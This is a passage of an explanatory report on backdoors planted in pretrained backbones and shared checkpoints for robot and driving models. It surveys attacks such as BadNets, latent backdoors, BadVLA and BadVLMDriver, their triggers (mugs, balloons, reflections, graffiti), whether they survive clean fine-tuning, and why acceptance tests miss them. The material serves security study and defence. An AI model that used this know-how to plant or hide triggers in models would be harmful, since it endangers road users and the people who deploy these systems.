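# Backdoored pretrained backbones and shared checkpoints in driving and robot models

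## How robot and driving policies are built from public models, and what a backdoor in one is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put there and that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a blue mug on the table or a red balloon in the street. Without it, the model works about as well as any other. Backdoors matter for robots and self-driving vehicles because their developers rarely train a model from nothing. They download a large public model, attach the parts that turn its output into movement, and train the result further on their own data. Someone who tampered with the download could have left a backdoor in it, and nobody can find one by reading through the model's several billion numbers. The risk then depends largely on whether the backdoor still works after the developers' own training.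 That training is "clean", meaning that it contains no triggers or malicious examples and is not designed to remove backdoors.

### From camera image to motor command

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant approach to multi-task robot manipulation. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and returns an action. *BadVLA* (2025), an early study of backdoors in these models, represents a typical robot arm's action as seven numbers. Three shift the gripper along each axis, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The policy computes a new action from a new image several times a second, so a mistake at one step changes the next image.

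The parts are easiest to tell apart in *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), an open 7-billion-parameter policy. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numerical features. A small network, the projector, converts those features into the form that a language model reads, so each patch takes a place in the sequence much as a word would. The language model then processes the patches and the instruction together. These three parts make up a vision-language model (VLM), which at this stage can only produce text. To make it produce motor commands, Kim and colleagues divided the range of each of the seven numbers in a command into 256 bins and gave each bin an entry in the language model's vocabulary, overwriting the 256 entries it used least. The model then outputs a motor command as seven vocabulary entries, one for each number.

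Many newer policies use a separate action head instead. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a 300-million-parameter network, called an action expert, to a VLM ten times its size. The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps into a sequence of 50 future actions, using the VLM's features at each step. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a simpler change to OpenVLA, in which a small network replaces the language model's output layer and produces continuous values directly. Researchers later tested a backdoor on this variant, OpenVLA-OFT.

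Either way, the action head gets information about the scene only through the VLM, which is the policy's backbone. In *π0.5* (2025), the successor to π0, information passes from the VLM to the action expert but never back. If an object on the table makes the backbone's features abnormal, the action head has no separate visual input to compare them with.

### Where the parts come from

OpenVLA is built on Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model that was itself built from public models. Two image models, SigLIP and DINOv2, supply its vision encoder, and Meta's Llama 2 supplies its language model. Researchers had already combined these and trained the result on about a million image-text and text-only samples. Kim and colleagues then trained Prismatic on 970,000 robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 robot datasets. They released OpenVLA as a base model, which is a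 checkpoint, or saved set of weights, for others to adapt. A lab can adapt it to its own robot arm with 10 to 150 demonstrations of the target task. Even a very open robot model can depend on earlier models that are less open. Kim and colleagues published their own data and code, but they note that SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 were available to them only as weights, without training data or training code.

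π0 has a shorter lineage. The company Physical Intelligence started with PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and trained it together with the new action expert on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The company then adapted the resulting base model to tasks such as folding laundry. It chose PaliGemma because it was convenient and small, and says any pretrained VLM would fit its framework.

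SmolVLA is an inexpensive policy from Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known model hub, a public site where people share checkpoints and data. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) built the policy on a ready-made VLM, SmolVLM-2, which combines SigLIP with a small language model, SmolLM2. They left the VLM unchanged and trained only the action expert, which has about 100 million of the policy's 450 million parameters. Their robot data came from 481 datasets that individuals had uploaded to the hub. Many of the written instructions in those datasets were vague or missing, so they used another public model, Qwen2.5-VL, to write new ones. Qwen2.5-VL therefore influenced what SmolVLA learned, although it contributed no weights.

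In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) built one robot system from three separate public models. For the policy that moves the robot, they started from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, and trained on 40,115 hours of robot data. They first blocked the actions' training signal before it reached the backbone, then trained everything together, and finally fine-tuned on a few demonstrations of each task. A higher-level planner decides what the robot should do next. Three of its models descend from the larger Qwen3.5-9B, and a fourth, which predicts what the scene will look like after a step, descends from the image editor Step1X-Edit.

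Driving models follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) feeds images from several cameras into a VLM backbone, Cosmos-Reason, which writes a short chain of reasoning about the road. A trajectory decoder then produces the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds, with one point every 0.1 seconds. NVIDIA, too, says the design can use any off-the-shelf VLM. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), version 1.5 has the same architecture but was trained with further reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) adds a planning expert and a 3D perception module to a pretrained VLM without changing the VLM's architecture.

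Such a lineage is harder to trace than it looks in diagrams. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the code NVIDIA released for Alpamayo 1 and found a language model derived from Qwen3-VL. The official description names the backbone as Cosmos-Reason 1, which derives from the older Qwen2.5-VL. The paper concludes only that the two may not share the same weights. The discrepancy may well have an innocent explanation, such as a later version of the backbone. Still, a team preparing to put the model in a car could not have determined from the documentation whose weights it was using.

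A team that leaves out the large public VLM relies on fewer suppliers, but it may still need a pretrained vision encoder. Chen and colleagues built a policy of 48.9 million parameters with no VLM and tested it on LIBERO, the simulated set of robot-arm tasks also used in most backdoor experiments with VLAs. LIBERO has four main suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the arrangement of objects, Object varies the things to be moved, Goal varies the instruction, and Long (also written LIBERO-10) strings several steps together. Each trial ends in success or failure, and Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials per task. Their policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials, level with OpenVLA-OFT at 97.1%. But its vision encoder started from DINOv2, and success fell to 78.1% when the same encoder started from random weights.

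### Fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that already works. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, about 7 billion in OpenVLA. A team can also freeze part of the model, which keeps that part's weights exactly as downloaded while the rest of the policy trains.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less hardware than full fine-tuning. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W (d rows, k columns) unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where r is a small number such as 32. The layer then computes with W + BA in place of W. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r is 32, the two thin matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. On a slightly smaller version of OpenVLA, Kim and colleagues found that LoRA trained 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and reached 68.2% task success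 against 69.7%, over 33 trials each. LoRA needed one graphics processor and full fine-tuning needed eight of the same kind, which makes LoRA the easy choice for a small lab.

A team can train a downloaded model for days and leave most of its weights unchanged. LoRA training keeps all the downloaded weights and adds a correction to them. Training with a frozen vision encoder leaves the supplier's encoder exactly as it was. This doesn't prove that a backdoor will survive, because the model's behaviour also depends on the parts that training changed.

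### What the attacker wants, and where the attacker gets in

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe three aims for the attacker. The tampered model must behave almost exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs. It must produce an action of the attacker's choosing when the trigger is in view. It must also keep responding to the trigger this way after a user has fine-tuned it on clean data that the attacker has never seen. This last aim, persistence, is a matter of degree in experiments, so researchers measure how often the trigger still works after clean fine-tuning.

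A backdoor differs from the better-known adversarial patch, a pattern that confuses a model nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attacker needs access to the weights or the training once, early on, and afterwards needs only an object to trigger it. Zhou and colleagues used a blue mug, while *BadVLA* used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Anyone can put a mug on a table, and the robot will react to it even if no attacker is nearby.

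*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attack records, separates where the attacker got in from where the trigger appears. It assigns a backdoor planted during training to the model supply chain, even if a camera later picks up the trigger. Guarding the camera feed would not protect the point where the attacker got in.

An attacker can enter the supply chain at three points, and the interpretation of every experiment on persistence depends on which point the attacker used.

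The earliest place to insert a backdoor is the general backbone or one of its parts, which could be a vision encoder, a language model or a finished VLM. An attacker at this stage cannot know which arm or car the model will control, or in what format it will output actions. The backdoor must also persist through robot training on the scale of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations, and then through a team's own fine-tuning. However, a backdoor in one shared component can reach several policies. OpenVLA and SmolVLA, for example, both use SigLIP.

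The next stage is the robot or driving base model, such as OpenVLA or π0. This model produces actions, so an attacker can tie the trigger directly to movement. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the base model until its release and has no control afterwards. The backdoor then has to survive a team's adaptation of the model to its own tasks, which may use only a few dozen demonstrations.

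The latest point at which a backdoor can enter is a checkpoint already fine-tuned for a task. *BadVLA* assumes a customer who cannot afford the computing and hires an outside firm to do the training. If the customer installs the result as delivered, the backdoor doesn't have to persist through any further training. It has to do so only if the customer, or someone who downloads the checkpoint from a hub, trains it further for another task. A high attack success rate at this point is therefore very weak evidence that a backdoor in a pretrained backbone would still work, because the backbone goes through far more training before it reaches a robot.

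### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Its definition varies from paper to paper, but *BadVLA* and Zhou and colleagues share one formula. It compares the attacked model with a clean model of the same kind, and it needs four success rates, one for each model with the trigger in the scene and one for each without:

ASR = (1 − attacked with trigger ÷ clean with trigger) × (attacked without trigger ÷ clean without trigger), capped at 1

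Zhou and colleagues report results for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial after clean fine-tuning. With the trigger present, the attacked model completed 2.0% of its trials and the clean model completed 96.2%. Without the trigger, the attacked model completed 95.6% and the clean model 96.9%. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 0.966, or 96.6%.

Dividing by the clean model's score with the trigger accounts for the chance that a trigger object, such as a mug on the table, could get in any robot's way. The second bracket penalises attacks that ruin the model even without the trigger. Two cruder attacks in *BadVLA* made the robot fail every trial with or without the trigger, so both score zero. The cap keeps the ASR from exceeding 100% when the attacked model beats the clean one on ordinary trials, as it did with the pixel-block trigger on LIBERO-Spatial,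 where the *BadVLA* model scored 96.7% and the clean model 95%.

The formula is less reliable at low ASRs. One comparison model in the tests by Zhou and colleagues completed 76.0% of LIBERO-Object trials without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no harm, yet the ASR is 15.3%, because the model had become worse at the task in general and the first bracket does not distinguish that from an attack. An ASR of 10 or 15% may therefore mean that no backdoor is left.

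The formula also leaves out what the robot does instead of its task, which matters more for judging the danger. A robot that freezes, one that drops the bowl, and one that carries out the attacker's exact plan all count the same. *BadVLA* describes the actions that follow its trigger as incoherent, random or divergent. Zhou and colleagues do train towards a chosen action, but their ASR still counts only failed tasks. In their demonstration on a real arm, the robot fails to knock over a bottle when the blue mug is in view. An ASR of 96.6% is good evidence that an attacker can make the robot fail on cue, which could be dangerous enough on a road, but it does not show that the attacker can control what the robot does instead.

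### Why acceptance tests miss it

A team that has adapted a downloaded model will normally test it before use by running it on its tasks and counting successes. On LIBERO-Spatial, the attacked model scored 95.6%, compared with 96.9% for a clean one. With 50 trials for each of ten tasks, the standard error on a score in that range is about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. The team would not see the gap because it has no clean version of the model to compare with.

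Running more trials would not help catch the backdoor, because the test scenes usually resemble the training scenes. Chen and colleagues note that LIBERO's evaluation follows the same distribution as its demonstrations. If the attacker's object is absent from the demonstrations, it will also be absent from the tests, whether a team runs 500 trials or 5,000. To catch the backdoor by testing, the team would have to guess the trigger and put it in front of the camera, and the attacker can choose any object as the trigger. The trigger can also be inconspicuous. In *BadVLA*, a patch covering 1% of the image still set off the backdoor, though somewhat less reliably than a larger one, and moving the patch from the centre of the frame to a corner made almost no difference.

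## A traffic-sign network retrained for another country's signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested whether a backdoor survives retraining years before anyone built a robot policy on a language model. In *BadNets*, they put a backdoor into a network that recognised US traffic signs, then retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The trigger still had an effect, though a smaller one than the paper's abstract suggests. In the same month, Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) warned in *Modular Learning Component Attacks* that harmful third-party components could compromise the machine-learning systems built from them.

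### The US network

Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time. Its lower, convolutional layers pass small filters over the picture to extract features. A side branch uses those features to propose regions where a sign might be. Fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, then sort each region into a class. The three classes in the US version were stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

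The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. In one version of the attack, each sticker made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

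In another version, the yellow square sticker made the network assign any sign to a random wrong class. This network classified 86.4% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the sticker. A clean network classified 90.0% correctly without the sticker and 82.0% with it.

Gu and colleagues then compared the average activity of the neurons in this second network's last convolutional layer with and without the sticker. They found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was there, while the other neurons behaved the same either way.

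### Retraining for Swedish signs

In the attack scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it using a method that several tutorials of the time recommended. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, widens the output from three classes to the five Swedish ones, and trains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues retrained a clean US network the same way for comparison. They also tried amplifying the sticker-sensitive neurons before release to see whether that would strengthen the backdoor after retraining.

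| Swedish network built from | Accuracy without sticker | Accuracy with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, moderately amplified | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, most amplified | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The Swedish network built from the backdoored download was more accurate on ordinary signs than the one built from the clean download, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked it. With the sticker on the signs, its accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, while the clean network's fell by 2.5. Gu and colleagues report an average drop of 25% in their abstract, but that figure fits only the amplified version, which scored 45.1% on signs with the sticker, 25 points below the clean network. Amplification also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, and at the highest setting the network was probably too inaccurate for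 anyone to want.

The sticker's effect varied considerably between classes. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 46.7%, while the clean network's fell by only 4.8 points. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 points and the clean one lost 17.3, so most of the drop came from the sticker itself rather than the backdoor.

Replacing task success with accuracy in the attack success rate (ASR) formula used for robot policies gives a rough measure of the backdoor's strength. The random-class backdoor had an ASR of about 94% on US signs. Retraining on Swedish signs weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, leaving an ASR of about 13%, or 34% with moderate amplification.

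### Why the sticker still had an effect

The user left the convolutional layers unchanged, so the neurons that detected the sticker remained. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons became active when the Swedish network processed an image containing a sticker. The new upper layers then received features that had not appeared in their training.

The arithmetic of training shows why clean data did not fix this. When training adjusts the weight w that connects a lower neuron to a neuron above it, the change follows

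change in w ∝ −(error signal at the upper neuron) × (activity of the lower neuron)

If the lower neuron is inactive on every clean Swedish sign, the second factor is always zero, and the weight stays at its random starting value no matter how many clean signs are used in training. When a sticker appears, the neuron becomes active, and its output passes through that untrained weight with an arbitrary effect. Enough of these effects together put some signs in the wrong class. Amplifying the neurons makes each effect larger, which fits the steeper losses in the table.

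This also explains why the attacker could still cause mistakes but could no longer choose which ones. In the US network, the upper layers had learned to turn the sticker signal into an answer that the attacker wanted. The user discarded those layers, and the Swedish classes did not include "speed limit".

### How a user might have downloaded it

The attack matters only if people would download a tampered network without noticing. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined two popular sources of pretrained models, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras model library, in the journal version of *BadNets*. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and compare with the one its publisher lists. Of 27 Caffe model pages, 20 listed no hash. The hash listed for one popular model, Network in Network, did not match its file. The page had 63 stars and 25 comments,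 and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch.

Caffe's download script checked hashes properly, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users probably downloaded models by hand. Keras listed a hash for every model, but a bug stopped its checking function from working. Gu and colleagues replaced a listed hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug and called for model authors to sign their files digitally, as software publishers already did.

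Hashes and signatures would stop someone from replacing a good model with a bad one before it reaches the user. They would not protect against a publisher who added the backdoor before signing. On today's hubs, the code distributed with a checkpoint also needs checking.

### Latent backdoors

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a backdoor that lets an attacker choose the mistake a retrained model makes, rather than just cause one. They called it latent because it does nothing until the victim's own retraining completes it. They considered ordinary backdoors a poor fit for shared models because these target an output class, and retraining replaces the output layer.

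A latent backdoor ties the trigger to features inside the network instead. Suppose the attacker wants a future network to see stop signs where there are none. The attacker alters the lower layers so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same features as a real stop sign. If F stands for the frozen lower layers and G for whatever the victim trains on top, then

F(any sign + trigger) ≈ F(stop sign), so G(F(any sign + trigger)) ≈ G(F(stop sign)) = "stop"

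The attacker needs to know only that G recognises stop signs. The better the victim trains G, the more reliably the backdoor works. The downloaded model doesn't need a stop-sign class, and without one, testing its outputs won't reveal the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues tested a backdoor in a network trained on German traffic signs. They froze its first six layers and retrained the last two on 17 classes of US signs. The retrained network classified every test image with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy on clean signs was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a network built from a clean download. The attack also succeeded every time when the attacker's only pictures of the target were 16 smartphone photos of real US stop signs. With a single photo, the average success rate fell to 67.1%.

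The attacker has to compute the trigger pattern and could not use just any household object, since random patterns worked less than 20% of the time on traffic signs. The attack also relies on the victim freezing the right layers. Yao and colleagues point out that the attacker can encourage this by recommending in the model's instructions which layers to freeze. Such advice would not have looked odd, because Google's and Facebook's own tutorials suggested retraining only the last layer.

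### Retraining the lower layers too

Yao and colleagues tested four defences on a face-recognition version of the attack. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a model's behaviour, did not recover the real one. Fine-Pruning removes little-used neurons, and removing enough of them to disable the backdoor left the network's accuracy below 11.5%. Blurring the input reduced the attack's success rate to under 20% only when it also reduced accuracy to below 65%.

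Retraining more of the network was the defence that worked. The attacker had placed the backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers, and the attack's success rate fell to 0% once retraining reached back far enough to change the layers that carried it. The network also lost some accuracy, because a small data set isn't enough to retrain a large network well. A user can't tell how far back to retrain, and the safe choice, retraining everything, loses the most accuracy.

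Later tests make that 0% look less dependable. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, compares partial and full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were fine-tuned on the same data set they were first trained on. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar comparison in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had a backdoor in a task that sorts text by sentiment and was later trained on mathematics and programming. In the table, the success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label.

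| Backdoor | Success with some layers frozen | Success after retraining everything |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, faces (Yao and colleagues) | 100% | 0% |
| Latent, same photographs (*TrojanZoo*) | 100% | 95.3% |
| BadNets type, same photographs (*TrojanZoo*) | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| Text sentiment (*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*) | 100% | 67% |

Freezing preserved the backdoor in every case. The BadNets type had started at a 72.4% success rate, so partial fine-tuning barely weakened it. Retraining the whole network had effects ranging from complete removal to almost none. This range is probably partly due to differences in how much the old features must change to fit the new data. In *TrojanZoo* they had to change very little because the task was the same. The language-model result supports this explanation, because training on the old task seems to have preserved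 the backdoor. When the researchers mixed clean examples of the original sentiment task into the later training, the backdoor's success rate rose from 67% back to 100%.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested a harder change of task. They took an image network pretrained on everyday photographs and retrained all of it to sort aerial scenes into 45 classes. The latent backdoor then succeeded 2.26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Its success rate before retraining was only 1.27%, as expected for a dormant backdoor, so it's unclear whether retraining erased the backdoor or it never took hold. Jin and colleagues also built a newer kind of backdoor that survived full retraining and succeeded 87% of the time in the same test, but it requires the attacker to guess the victim's type of task in advance.

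### From road signs to robot policies

A sign classifier takes one picture and returns one label from a short list. A VLA also takes an instruction, so a trigger might change its output under one instruction but not another. A latent backdoor works by making triggered inputs resemble a target class, and a stream of gripper movements has no obvious equivalent of a class like "stop sign".

Gu and Yao scored each picture separately, counting each wrong label as a success for the attacker. A robot keeps acting on new images, so it may recover from a bad movement once the trigger leaves the camera's view, or a small error may put it somewhere its training never covered. Researchers therefore need to examine the robot's whole path. Zhou and colleagues did this for their poisoned robot model and found that fine-tuning on clean data partly corrected the path but left a noticeable deviation.

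The largest difference is in which parts of the model retraining changes. In *BadNets*, the user kept the lower layers unchanged and replaced the upper ones, which readily explains why the backdoor survived. SmolVLA comes close to this because its developers trained only the action expert, and the BadVision attack targets a vision encoder that other teams reuse inside larger models. But many teams fine-tune every part of a policy a little, for example with LoRA, and replace almost nothing. The *BadNets* explanation depends on frozen layers, so it can't be used to predict whether a backdoor would survive this kind of fine-tuning.

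## A driving assistant built on a third-party vision-language model

Some driving systems use a vision-language model (VLM) to recommend actions in words, such as slowing down or changing lanes, based on camera images. Conventional software then turns these recommendations into steering and speed. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) showed that a supplier could make such a model recommend sudden acceleration whenever a particular everyday object is in view. They presented the attack, which they named BadVLMDriver, at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. When they fine-tuned the tampered model on clean data, the backdoor almost disappeared, whereas the traffic-sign backdoor in *BadNets* had survived retraining in a weakened form.

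### Five objects and two dangerous instructions

The attacker in this scenario is the company that supplies the VLM. It has full access to the weights and adds the backdoor before delivery. The customer then builds the model into a car.

Ni and colleagues attacked two open general-purpose VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They used image-editing software to add one of five objects to each street scene they took from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings made with six cameras around a car. In the prompt, they told the model that it was driving the car and asked for the safe action. The attacker wanted the model to recommend either sudden braking or sudden acceleration when the object was in view.

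The attack success rate (ASR) here is the percentage of images containing the object for which the model recommends the attacker's action. Ni and colleagues measured it on 1,000 nuScenes images held out of training.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
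| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% |

On the same images without the object, the models recommended the attacker's action at most 3.7% of the time. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 83.3% rather than 89.5% for LLaVA-1.5 with the balloon as the object and acceleration as the attacker's action.

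The acceleration results are easier to interpret than the braking ones, because a clean model might well recommend braking for a football in the road. Unlike the formula used for robot arms, this ASR does not correct for that.

The same editing software added objects to both the attacker's training images and the test images, so the model may have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the object. Real photographs have no such traces. Ni and colleagues collected 100 photographs of people holding red balloons, some of which they took themselves, and the tampered LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of them. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. The attack tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many parked bicycles.

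Benchmark scores would have given a customer little reason to suspect tampering. On VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about images, the clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.83 and the ten tampered versions scored between 79.55 and 79.68. On GQA, a similar test, the clean model scored 63.28 and the tampered versions all scored at least 62.87.

### Fine-tuning on clean back-camera images

To test whether the backdoor persists, Ni and colleagues took the LLaVA-1.5 models with the football trigger and trained them further on clean images from the nuScenes back camera, although the attack had used the front camera. They tried 600, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 and 3,000 images, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) for braking and acceleration each time. The ASR started at 70.5% for braking and 65.2% for acceleration, generally fell as the number of clean images rose, and reached about zero with 3,000.

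The location of the backdoor helps to explain this. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 usually leaves its vision encoder frozen and trains the projector and the language model, and Ni and colleagues implanted the backdoor in the same way. The unchanged encoder could presumably already recognise a football. The attacker added a connection, in the projector or language model, between the football and the advice to accelerate. If the clean fine-tuning also followed the usual method, it could change every weight that the attacker had changed. In *BadNets*, by contrast, the sticker-detecting neurons were in layers that the user never retrained.

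MiniGPT-4's language model stayed frozen during the attack, and the model's ASR averaged 67% over the ten combinations in the table, compared with 74% for LLaVA-1.5. Ni and colleagues suggest that freezing the language model made the association harder to learn. The lower ASR also hints that much of the backdoor is stored in the language model when it is trained during the attack. They did not try to remove the backdoor from MiniGPT-4, so it's unclear whether a backdoor confined to fewer weights is easier or harder to erase.

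The result covers only one model and one trigger, the football, which was among the weaker triggers. The balloon and the cone might have lasted longer. Later attackers designed backdoors to resist fine-tuning, but Ni and colleagues did not try to. They also report only the ASR after the clean training, not the quality of the model's other answers, and a model that had become worse at giving any driving advice would also have a low ASR.

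A second experiment produced the same outcome. *BEAT* (2025) describes a backdoor in VLMs that control simulated household robots. When a knife is in view, for example, the robot abandons its task, picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa. The ASR, which counts only trials in which the robot achieves the attacker's goal, reached 77.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B in the simulator with the knife. A clean fine-tuning test modelled on that of Ni and colleagues reduced the ASR to 0% after a few training steps. Here too, the attacker had trained only the language part of the open models and left the vision part fixed.

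### Whether the defence costs too much

Ni and colleagues argue that removing the backdoor takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean VLM, which makes the defence impractical for driving companies that rely on other people's models. *BEAT* makes the same argument, even though its own backdoor disappeared after only a few steps.

The argument is weak for any company that was going to fine-tune anyway. A team that wants a general-purpose VLM to produce a path, as in Alpamayo-R1, has to train it further wherever the model came from. Such a team already plans to fine-tune on clean data, so if that also removes the backdoor, the removal takes no extra work.

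Also, 3,000 images is not a large number in this field. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) used 28,130 short clips from nuScenes to fine-tune a single driving model. Fine-tuning with LoRA would take even less compute, although nobody has shown that it would have removed this backdoor as thoroughly.

The cost matters more to a company that installs a VLM unchanged. Even then, the alternative is fine-tuning, which is far cheaper than building a VLM from scratch. Ni and colleagues' conclusion depends on how many carmakers use third-party models unchanged, but they give no figures for this.

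A better reason for concern is that the customer could not tell whether the defence had worked. Ni and colleagues knew that the trigger was a football, so they could measure the attack success rate as it fell and see that 600 images were not enough. A carmaker that did not know the trigger might stop training too early, or freeze the part of the model that holds the backdoor, and never find out. Its own data might also be less effective at removing the backdoor, because the clean images in the experiment came from the same collection of recordings as the attacker's, and training for a different task would change the model differently.

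### Reflections, graffiti and translated questions

Two later attacks on driving VLMs use less conspicuous triggers. Both assume the attacker has tampered with the examples used to fine-tune the model for driving, so the backdoor enters after the general VLM is downloaded. Neither study tested whether the backdoor would survive further fine-tuning on clean data.

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a faint reflection as the trigger, like one a driver might see in a windscreen. The trigger makes the model put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer, such as a funny story or a notice that its software is out of date. The aim is to delay the answer until it is too late to be useful.

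Liu and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion), using DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes. Their ASR is the percentage of images containing the reflection for which the model outputs the irrelevant passage. It ranged from 0% to 45.8% for Qwen2-VL and from 13.4% to 42.9% for LLaMA-Adapter, depending on the object reflected and the passage. The reflection was much less reliable than the balloon, but it did not have to appear in the camera the attacker had chosen. In one test, a backdoor trained on front-camera reflections had an ASR of 43.1% in the front camera and 37.3% in the back one.

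Liu and colleagues discuss possible defences, including removing reflections from images and raising an alarm when an answer is unusually long, but they did not implement any, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive them.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined a visual trigger with a language trigger. They used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the images, and they translated the question to the model from English into Chinese. They attacked two small question-answering models for driving, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. With both triggers present, the attack success rate averaged 86.7% on the smaller model and 90.0% on the larger one over three levels of tampering.

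Graffiti was a much weaker trigger than translation. When Wang and colleagues used graffiti alone, the average ASR was 30.0% on the smaller model and 11.7% on the larger. With translation alone, it was 85.0% and 95.0%. An attacker who added graffiti would therefore achieve little without also controlling the language of the question, which in a car probably comes from the software or a passenger. Every individual ASR in the paper is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with only 20 triggered test cases. A five-point gap between two versions would then be a difference of one test case, which means very little.

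The tampered models did better than the clean ones on most measures of ordinary answer quality. The larger model's BLEU-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to an average of 63.6. As with the Swedish signs, anyone choosing by score would have picked the tampered model. Wang and colleagues leave methods for removing the backdoor to future work and report no test of clean fine-tuning.

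### From bad advice to a bad manoeuvre

All of these driving experiments measured the VLM's text output. Nobody connected the tampered VLM to a real or simulated car, so the 92% for the red balloon is the rate of dangerous advice, not collisions.

Ni and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a hybrid. The VLM makes high-level decisions, for example about merging in heavy traffic, and a conventional planner that runs much more often converts each decision into precise control signals. Such a planner typically generates many candidate paths and speeds, discards the unsafe ones, and chooses the best of the rest. A simple collision check discards a candidate if, at any time t within the next few seconds,

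distance between the car's planned position at t and an object's predicted position at t < safety margin

Advice to accelerate changes which candidates the planner prefers, but not necessarily which ones pass the check. If a child with a red balloon is crossing 20 metres ahead, every candidate that speeds up along the lane would bring the car within the safety margin. The check would discard them all, and the car would slow down despite the advice.

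This protection works only if the system detects the child and predicts the child's movement correctly, and if the check can overrule the VLM. It helps less while the child is still standing on the pavement. The system predicts no collision yet, so the check lets the car accelerate, and the car would then be going faster if the child stepped into the road.

Sudden braking is harder to catch. A hard stop keeps the car away from everything in front of it, so a check for obstacles ahead won't reject it. The danger is that the vehicle behind may hit the car. A planner could limit how hard the car brakes when there is no obstacle, but a strict limit would also weaken real emergency stops.

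The effect of the reflection attack depends on whether the planner waits for the VLM. Liu and colleagues measured answer length in words, not response time. In one case, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8 when the reflection was present. At an assumed 50 words per second, the extra words would take about one second, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. The delay would affect a planner much less if it continued with its last safe plan instead of waiting.

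### Policies that output a path

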